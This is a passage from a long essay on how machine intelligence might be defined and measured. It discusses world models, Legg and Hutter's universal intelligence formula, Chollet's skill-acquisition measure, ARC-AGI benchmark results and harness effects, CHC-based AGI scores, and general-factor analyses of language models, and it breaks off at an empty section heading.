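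Gilestro argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that such evidence makes it harder to dismiss language models as mere mimics. That seems right, since a system that only copied sequences of moves would not need to represent a board. But this does not show that Othello-GPT is intelligent, because it models only a 64-square board.

Other programs write out the rule they find. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for short programs that fit the data well. A version called AlexNot-ODE rediscovered differential equations from physics, the life sciences and business using sparse, noisy measurements. A differential equation gives the rate at which something changes, much as the logistic map gives the change from one year to the next. Language models can also write explicit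 rules. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has produced symbolic models of games.

AlexNot-ODE gets an explicit law from data, which neither of ECMWF's weather models does. An explicit law lets people see what the system has found and change a number in it to ask "what if". However, the laws it found were already known, and people had chosen what to measure. Deciding which quantities matter was a large part of Newton's achievement.

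### Is answering "what if" questions enough?

Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, they say that having a world model requires "only the ability to predict what would happen if ...". A language model has some of this ability if it can explain why a glass that broke on a tiled floor might have survived a fall onto carpet.

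The philosopher Ali Hasan objects that this conflicts with Searle's Chinese room argument, which Chen and colleagues do not address. Searle's rule book could include rules for answering "what if" questions, so he could answer them in Chinese and, in his view, still not understand them. Hasan is right that this matters if a world model is supposed to provide genuine understanding. But a system may represent how one thing depends on another whether or not Searle is right about meaning. Testers would have to ask the kind of question Chen and colleagues have in mind to find out whether it does.

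Another problem with their definition is that the one-line program for the logistic map meets it. The program can compute what would happen to the population for any value of *r*, so it has a world model of a very small world. Chen and colleagues can accept this, because they also require breadth for general intelligence. But then a world model is evidence of intelligence only if it is broad.

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) proposes a stricter criterion. He argues that intelligence starts with the ability to model a changing world, infer the likely effects of one's actions and choose flexibly among those actions. Mice can do this without language, using brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. Tenenbaum doubts that these abilities simply emerge from learning to predict patterns. The orbit experiments support his doubt, but Othello-GPT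 shows that a network can learn at least a partial model of a changing world this way.

### Are minds too complex to model?

Landgrebe and Smith go further and argue that no machine could ever match human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, give two premises:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system.
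2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that allows it to operate inside a computer.

They are materialists, so they do not claim that the mind is more than physical. They define a complex system as one that draws energy from outside, behaves differently in different contexts, and keeps changing its parts and how they interact. Such systems are also chaotic, so small differences at the start can become large later.

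Their 2026 paper puts most weight on another property, non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble described by Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all possible outcomes grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins and loses equally often loses about 5 per cent a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95.

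Machine learning normally assumes that future cases will come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption repeatedly fails for human behaviour and its surroundings because they are non-ergodic, so success on past data does not guarantee success on future data. The change in *r* from 3.9 to 3.5 is a small example of this problem.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, but the machine may still succeed. Non-ergodicity does not by itself make a process impossible to model either. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet two multipliers and their probabilities describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems are not so simple. That is true, so their argument has to rest on the other features of such systems.

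In an earlier paper, *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compared machines' partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast's partial emulation of the weather. The comparison also helps their opponents, because partial forecasts are still useful, and models that learn from data have improved them. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) objects that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that a perfect model of human cognition is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible.

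In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Simon grants that there are complex systems nobody can adequately model, but asks how people manage to live among them. He points out that people cannot predict whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. People do not cope with complex systems in the sense of mastering them, and if coping only means getting by with rules of thumb, computers can use those too.

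Landgrebe and Smith answer that intelligence is the ability to respond well to new situations without preparation, and that people have it. They predict that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this prediction is already false, because Claude found a proof for the invariant subspace problem that nobody had written before. They could still say that conversations and markets, unlike mathematics, have no fixed rules. This is a reasonable doubt about how far the mathematical results generalise, but it does not prove that machines cannot cope with conversations or markets.

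Simon also argues that a machine could have human-level intelligence without being a copy of any particular person. The logistic map illustrates the difference. If *r* is 3.9, a population that starts at 0.2 will be at about 0.34 after eleven years, while one that starts at 0.201 will be at about 0.72. Someone who can measure the population only to the nearest hundredth cannot predict which will happen, yet a one-line program can produce behaviour of this kind. In the same way, a computer might be unable to predict what a particular person will decide but still make decisions as intelligently. Simon compares this to the drum machines of the 1980s, which could not reproduce every nuance of a human drummer but did make music.

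Landgrebe and Smith object that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one of that brain's possible paths, and so could not predict an open environment. But a living brain also follows only one path and cannot predict such an environment. If these limits do not stop the brain from being intelligent, it is hard to see why they would stop the simulation.

They make a stronger point when they say that nobody has the equations or measurements for such a simulation, which they think would have to include about 10²⁶ particles. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon copy a brain in full detail, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a machine can be intelligent, because the developers of today's AI systems did not start from a model of the brain.

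## Intelligence as success across environments and as speed of learning

Machine intelligence can be defined without mentioning the brain. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would cover people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, so they considered only how well each of them performs. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) draws on existing definitions by psychologists and AI researchers to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turns this definition into a formula.

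### Adding up success

In their framework, an agent is anything that acts, and it takes turns with an environment. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. Chess can be an environment with a reward for winning, and a maze can be one with a reward for reaching the exit. The "universal intelligence" of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

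- **π** is the agent, and **Υ(π)** is its score.
- **μ** is an environment. The sum, **Σ**, runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
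- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests rely on it too. When a question asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *k*, but it gives 58 for the fifth. Legg and Hutter want agents that favour the simpler rule to do better on average.

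If there were only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/4 and 1/32.

| Agent | Reward where K = 2 | Reward where K = 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the complex environment | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.141 |
| Specialist in the simple environment | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The generalist scores four and a half times as much as the complex-environment specialist, despite being only half as good in that environment. But the simple-environment specialist outscores both, so breadth does not in itself earn a higher score. Breadth helps because the full sum contains a great many fairly simple environments, and an agent that can handle only one of them misses most of the available reward.

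Legg and Hutter apply their measure to Deep Blue. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learning program would outrank it by keeping a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeating whatever had worked best. Legg and Hutter defend this ranking by pointing out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. A calculator would also score badly, because it can do almost nothing other than sums.

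The formula does not depend on how an agent works. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an enormous look-up table, as long as it succeeds. Anyone persuaded by Block's argument will reject their definition.

### Problems with the weights

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, because no general procedure can find K. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to defining a random sequence as one with no pattern at all, which is a good definition even though nobody can check for every possible pattern. A tester could estimate an agent's score by trying the agent in a large sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that also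 counts running time. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test of this kind in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

A worse problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs it. Switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits. That hardly matters when K is in the millions, but each bit doubles or halves a weight. Suppose that on another machine the 5-bit environment in the example takes 2 bits and the 2-bit one takes 5. The agent that scored 0.031 now scores 0.25 and overtakes the generalist, which still scores 0.141, although neither agent has changed.

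Legg and Hutter knew that their measure depends on the choice of reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this dependence makes the measure "entirely subjective".

The preference for simple environments is also open to question. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits. A hospital or a law court presumably takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so success there would add almost nothing to the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects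 Occam's razor as a reason for giving simple environments more weight.

These objections do not refute the informal idea, but they mean that the formula cannot decide close comparisons, such as whether a theorem-proving system is more intelligent than a person. Legg and Hutter were not even sure that a human would score higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

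### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objects to judging intelligence by skill alone. He argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at any given task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. The resulting system may be excellent at that task but unable to do anything else well.

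This gives a reason for Brooks's warning against inferring general competence from a machine's skill at one task. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using a general ability. A chess program may have reached the same level without one. Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Each task contributes roughly this much to the total:

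skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

The total is an average over many tasks, weighted by how much the tester values each one.

**Priors** are the share of a solution that the system already has before training starts. If the shortest program that does the task well enough is 1,000 bits long, and producing it from the untrained system takes only 200 more bits, the priors are 0.8. Knowledge irrelevant to the task barely counts.

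**Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives in training. Noise does not count, nor does repetition of what the system has already learned. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from ten lessons and a slow learner needs a hundred, Chollet counts only ten lessons as experience for the fast learner but all hundred for the slow one.

**Generalization difficulty** is how much the solution differs from the simplest behaviour that would have been perfect in training. It is zero if the simplest rule from training is good enough for the test. Chollet gives the example of a program that has to label points on a line. In training, −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is to label positive numbers "true", but in the test −0.1 is also "true". A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearest one would have got this right.

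Suppose two systems start with priors of 0.2 and reach a skill of 1 at a task with a difficulty of 0.6. The first needs 0.4 of experience, so it scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs 1.0 of experience, so it scores 0.6/(0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. By this measure, the second is half as intelligent as the first, although it performs just as well.

Chollet's measure gives a calculator no credit for its sums, because it adjusts a task's difficulty for what the system starts with, and a calculator starts with the complete solution. This is a more satisfying answer to the calculator puzzle than Legg and Hutter's. A box of a thousand separate devices, each perfect at one job, would have breadth, but Chollet's measure would still give it zero for those jobs.

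Chollet's formula shares some weaknesses with Legg and Hutter's, since it also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general. Its results also depend on which tasks the tester includes and how much each is worth. Chollet presents it as a useful guide for research, not as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that acquiring skills efficiently is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one way of showing intelligence.

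### From coloured grids to unexplained games

Chollet also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). It consists of coloured-grid puzzles like those in Beger and Mitchell's experiments, each with a new rule to infer. To compare people and machines fairly, he wanted the puzzles to assume only the "core knowledge" that psychologists think humans are born with, which covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The puzzles use no words or symbols that people have to learn.

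Language models did badly at first. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that scores on ARC-AGI-1, the original version, rose from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained on the public practice puzzles, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. Scores on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, also rose quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the best score in that year's competition as 24 per cent, on puzzles that people could solve without training. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5 per cent, according to the *Results* published by ARC Prize, which runs the tests and which Chollet co-founded.

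ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games that come without instructions. At each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody tells the player which cells form an object, what the actions do or how to win, so the player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so that developers cannot train a system on the games it will face.

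The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a baseline set by first-time human players. A system scores 100 per cent if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the baseline. This is a high standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.

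The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch that every leading model scored below 1 per cent. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and over 90 per cent on the grid puzzles. Skill at inferring a rule from given examples evidently did not carry over to finding the examples oneself.

The result changed greatly in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on hidden games with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

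ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25 per cent and the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent. The winning systems can run offline, without using a company's model over the internet. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

### The same model with a better memory

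The harness, the software around the model, accounts for much of the difference between these scores. In July, the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. It kept the model's earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised the history when it grew too long, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move would probably play badly too.

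ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The higher scores are evidence about the model, and not only about the whole system, provided that the harness does not do the thinking itself. A model cannot play a game at all without a harness, and Harding and Sharadin's definition of an ability allows for any background conditions that reliably bring it out. The Provider Adapter clearly does not do the thinking, since it gives the model only the model's own earlier work.

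Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, is a less clear case. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, Claude models scored about 99 per cent on the public games without changes to their parameters. The figure is slightly inflated because the researchers reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. More importantly, people had supplied a general strategy for investigating an unknown game. In Chollet's terms, that strategy is part of the system's priors, and a fair measure would count it against the system.

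GPT-6 Astra seems to have needed less help of this kind. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them, even though ARC Prize's two harnesses only preserve notes or reasoning.

The model seems to supply the ability to learn the game, but the model and harness together seem to do the learning. The model's parameters do not change while it plays, so whatever it discovers lasts only as long as the harness keeps a record of it, much as Otto's memories depend on his notebook.

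Comparisons between models are harder to defend because the order depends on the harness, much as the order of Legg and Hutter's agents depends on the reference machine. With the Standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 per cent, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's overall table, GPT-6.2 has 100 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 has 97.72 per cent.

### Few moves after a long training

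ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes during a game but not its earlier training, whereas Chollet's formula counts both. Suppose two players finish a new game equally well and each needs 0.1 of experience, so a count of their actions would rate them equally. One is a novice with priors of 0.1, and the other has practised thousands of similar games and has priors of 0.8. Under Chollet's formula, the novice's total is 0.2 and the practised player's is 0.9, so the novice is 4.5 times as efficient, even before any adjustment for difficulty.

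Chollet's own 2019 rules say that a test of this kind should not include AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. Language models have trained on a large part of everything people have written, so by that rule they should not be taking the test. Hiding the games stops a system from memorising them, but developers can still give it practice at games of the same type.

On the other hand, the human testers had years of experience with objects, puzzles and probably video games, and evolution had shaped their brains before that. Chollet argues that evolution can pass on only a limited amount of information, so it is unlikely to close the gap. Most of what a language model has learned, such as the history of Rome, is no use in a game about coloured squares and hardly counts towards the model's priors, but nobody can calculate how much of the rest counts.

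A few systems have solved some ARC puzzles with little training. ARC Prize describes CompressARC, a network that trains only on the puzzle it has to solve. It scored about 20 to 34 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, several times as much as GPT-4o, but only about 4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a small model, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. These scores are well below GPT-6.2's 95.8 per cent, but they are much closer to measuring what Chollet wanted to measure.

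Counting actions also leaves out the thinking between them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that true intelligence solves problems with minimal resources, so it shows costs next to scores. GPT-6 Astra's run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000. But thinking longer did not always cost more. With the Standard harness, the model cost $26,000 to run at its highest reasoning setting and $48,000 at its medium setting, because it needed fewer moves when it thought more before each one.

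GPT-6 Astra's small number of actions is therefore evidence that it learns quickly in an unfamiliar situation. But Chollet's definition requires a system to have learned efficiently over its whole history, and the number of actions is not evidence of that.

### Does it matter how long learning took?

A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model trains on. Some people therefore deny that such models are intelligent. Chen and colleagues reply in their *Nature* article that a slow learner can become as good a player as a fast one.

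Legg and Hutter say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not consider it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They want to measure how much an agent can achieve, and they treat the resources it uses as a separate matter. But an agent that learns quickly from experience can still score higher on their measure, because a slower agent may miss rewards while it works out its environment.

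The reply is right about the skill itself. If two people play chess equally well, it doesn't matter to their next game that one took ten years to learn and the other took two. But if someone changed the rules, the fast learner would probably adapt sooner. Slow learning suggests that a system will cope badly with something new, and coping with new things is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

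For language models, this sign has become less reliable. After very long training, GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most of the people who tried them. A system that learned slowly in training can evidently learn quickly afterwards. However, the games are a narrow sample, since they are turn-based, abstract and always solvable. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

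### Doing more with less

The last of these proposals concerns how many ideas a system needs. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell describe intelligence as doing "more with less". Their example is the inverse square law, by which a force or signal falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles. Physicists found it in gravity and, by analogy, applied it to electric charges and sound. A good mathematician similarly explains many things with a few basic ideas, but may well be poor at arithmetic.

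Calculators, by contrast, contain efficient methods for many kinds of sum, so Krakauer and colleagues call them capable. They do not call calculators intelligent, because a calculator cannot draw an analogy between its methods or modify one to do something new. This requirement is close to the standard of transfer that Carla met and Ben did not.

Krakauer and colleagues use the same distinction to question claims about "emergent" abilities in language models. On a test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. Many researchers call such a jump emergence, but Krakauer and colleagues argue that emergence requires a new and simpler level of organisation, as when physicists predict the flow of water from its pressure and mass without following every molecule. In their view,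 a system has emergent intelligence if it uses such simplifications internally to solve a broad range of problems.

They thought that language models had shown emergent capability at best, partly because the models use a lot of energy and partly because Anthropic found that even a simple answer can involve an enormous web of internal causes. But the complexity of that web is weak evidence, since a neuron-by-neuron description of a human thought would also be enormous. Their own standard is whether a simpler description also works, and sometimes one does. For example, Anthropic's researchers explained an answer about Dallas by a single intermediate step, Texas.

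Results from 2026 also count against the verdict of Krakauer and colleagues, at least where "less" means fewer ideas. GPT-6 Astra reduced whole games to short lists of rules. Claude found its counterexample for invariant subspaces by changing one part of OpenAI's construction, much like the minimal modification of an old idea that Krakauer and colleagues admire in mathematicians.

Their argument is stronger where "less" means fewer resources. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took thousands of agents, whereas human mathematicians work with one brain each. But the proof would have contained the same ideas if it had taken a tenth of the computing. As Legg and Hutter thought, this kind of efficiency seems to be more about how many resources a system needs to be intelligent than about whether it is intelligent.

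## Intelligence as a profile of human abilities

Psychologists measure human intelligence by giving people a range of short tests, such as repeating digits, defining words, completing a visual pattern or quickly comparing shapes, and seeing how each person does relative to others. This doesn't require a formula that covers every possible environment. Some researchers now assess machines in much the same way.

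### What the general factor describes

People who do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) puts the average correlation between tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise together exactly. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that could account for these correlations. The largest is a general factor, *g*. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that *g* accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in people's scores, and that researchers have found a similar factor in dogs and orangutans.

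The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model arranges human abilities in three layers, with *g* at the top. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities in the middle layer, including reasoning about unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory, visual processing, speed and smell. The bottom layer has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as memory span.

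The general factor, *g*, describes how people differ. If everyone were a copy of the same clever person, they could all still reason and remember, but their scores would not vary, so there would be no general factor. Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered basic facts about memory by testing only himself, but nobody could discover *g* that way. Gignac and Szodorai report that the psychologist Arthur Jensen thought some general property of the brain must produce the correlations, yet denied that *g* is a psychological process.

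Test scores can correlate even if no single ability contributes to all the tests. Suppose memory, speed and vocabulary are unrelated and vary equally from person to person. One test depends equally on memory and speed, another on speed and vocabulary, and a third on vocabulary and memory. Any two tests share one ability, so their scores correlate at 0.5. Factor analysis will produce a general factor that accounts for half the variation, much as in real data, although no ability contributes to all three tests. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised this kind of objection a century ago against Charles Spearman, who had proposed *g*.

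Some evidence points to a common cause within individuals. Gignac and Szodorai describe a study in which 101 people took nine tests of memory and speed on 100 occasions over six months. When a person's working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) was better than usual, their memory for events tended to be better too. This link was weaker than the one found by comparing different people, and a good night's sleep might explain it just as well as a general ability.

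### Scoring a machine like a person

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used the CHC model to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They left out physical abilities and scored AI systems on ten others, each worth 10 points. Each ability covers several narrower ones, with sample tasks adapted from human tests. There is no fixed set of questions, so evaluators use the best tests available to judge whether a system can do each kind of task. They should also reword questions in case the system has memorised the answers.

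| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | **27** | **57** |

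Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, their weakest ability. A system would show this ability by recalling an address from yesterday's conversation or consistently applying a correction it received last week.

No score seems to have been published for a model newer than GPT-5. An August 2026 copy of the project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still cites GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, also takes its scores from Hendrycks and colleagues' table. A newer model would probably score higher on some abilities. GPT-5 scored zero on "adaptation", working out an unstated rule from feedback, but GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

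Developers often compensate for a model's poor memory by giving it a search tool or a long record to reread. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of general ability. By their standard, the harness that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves would not count as memory storage. Excluding it is reasonable if the aim is to measure each ability separately, but a score of zero for memory is weak evidence that a system lacks intelligence. Henry Molaison still scored above average on intelligence tests after brain surgery in 1953 left him unable to form lasting memories of events.

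The list of abilities has a clear advantage over a collection of benchmarks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists fixed the list in advance, so a system cannot pass by excelling at a favourable selection of tasks. The paper also notes that the definition requires coverage of the ten abilities but not transfer to new conditions. A system could therefore satisfy the definition with ten sets of well-practised skills.

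### The same average from opposite abilities

Equal weighting also causes problems. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines an AI that scores 90 per cent on speed and zero on memory storage. Its speed earns it 9 points towards AGI, even though it cannot retain anything from one session to the next.

Two systems can even have the same total with opposite abilities. Suppose a test covers four abilities:

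| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Mathematics | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Memory storage | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Visual processing | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Ordinary average | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 30% | 30% | 50% |

System A could pass a written examination but would forget its user's instructions by the next day. System B would fail the examination but might learn its way around a warehouse. Both have the same average score, so an employer cannot use that average to choose between them.

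*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the ordinary average with a measure based on coherence. The geometric mean, which for four scores is the fourth root of their product, is a simple way to penalise uneven abilities. It distinguishes System C from the other two but gives A and B the same score, as will any formula that treats the four abilities alike. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total could mislead, and recommend publishing the whole profile with it.

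### Intelligence or achievement?

Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve *novel* goals. Under this definition, a good profile may reflect achievement or expertise rather than intelligence. Achievement is what someone has learned to do in a particular subject through teaching or practice, and expertise is mastery gained through a great deal of both.

They illustrate the difference with two students who practised repeating strings of digits. Most adults can repeat about seven digits. After some 250 hours of practice, the students could repeat 68 and 82, and one reached 106 after another 350 hours. Such gains rarely spread to other abilities. In a separate study, people who practised with digits did not get better at remembering letters.

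AI developers often train their systems on the content of the tests, so the systems are in much the same position as those students. Gignac and Szodorai therefore concluded in 2024 that there was more evidence of "artificial achievement" and expertise than of artificial intelligence.

Their distinction explains why a high benchmark score can mean little, but it depends on how new a task has to be. They say that a valid intelligence test allows no practice with similar problems. A mathematician who proves a new theorem has practised on similar problems for years, yet few people would call the proof mere achievement. If the theorem is novel enough to show the mathematician's intelligence, the counterexample for invariant subspaces should be novel enough to show Claude's. The 2024 conclusion fits the models of that time better than the strongest ones of 2026.

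### A general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in language models. They started with 3,862 models from a public repository, removed closely related models and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation, considerably more than in people.

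This could mean that some models have more of a general ability, but a simpler possibility is that some store more information. If we looked up the answers to history and medicine quizzes in 591 encyclopedias of different sizes, the larger ones would do better on both subjects. The scores would correlate, and factor analysis would find a general factor even though none of the encyclopedias can think.

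Language models also differ in size and in the amount of text used to train them. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on the general factor, but parameter count accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in scores. Ilić and Gignac did not have enough information about the models' training data to test how much of the remaining variation the data explained.

The tests were also similar. Nine of the 12 came from one collection of exam-style questions, and none covered spatial ability, memory span or speed. The three tests of specialised knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost interchangeable. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this similarity may have inflated the factor, and they leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement. Shared training explains their result at least as well as a general ability does.

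### Estimating abilities from benchmark questions

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, wanted profiles that would predict how a system will do on new tasks. They compare a benchmark score to a high jumper's success rate. Knowing that the athlete has cleared 85 per cent of attempts is of little use without the height of the bar, and it would be more useful to know that the athlete can clear two metres.

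The researchers had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how much each of about 19,500 benchmark questions demanded of 18 abilities. They dropped two abilities because the ratings disagreed, and merged the other 16 into eight because many questions demanded several at once. They then estimated each system's level of each ability from the questions it got right.

If a question demands only one ability, and leaving out a constant, the estimated chance of success is:

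1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand))

A system with an ability of 3 has an 88 per cent chance of correctly answering a question that demands 1, and a 12 per cent chance on one that demands 5. When a question demands several abilities, the weakest matters most. If a system exceeds one demand by 3 and falls short of another by 1, averaging the two margins would give it a 73 per cent chance, but the researchers' formula gives 42 per cent.

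They applied this method to six systems from Google and OpenAI, and the profiles had similar shapes. The systems were strongest in factual knowledge, social understanding and language. They were weakest in planning, in reasoning about how to use things to reach a goal, and in keeping track of objects. The best system overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out most in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next best system scored 2.37.

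Comparing two systems on the same ability, as with planning, is safer than comparing two abilities, because Prunty and colleagues do not assume that a demand of 4 on one ability is as hard as a demand of 4 on another. They have also not yet checked the levels against human performance. The apparent weakness in tracking objects may therefore partly reflect how they set the scale. The six systems included small models such as GPT-4o-mini and none of the strongest models of late 2026.

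### The case against a single scale

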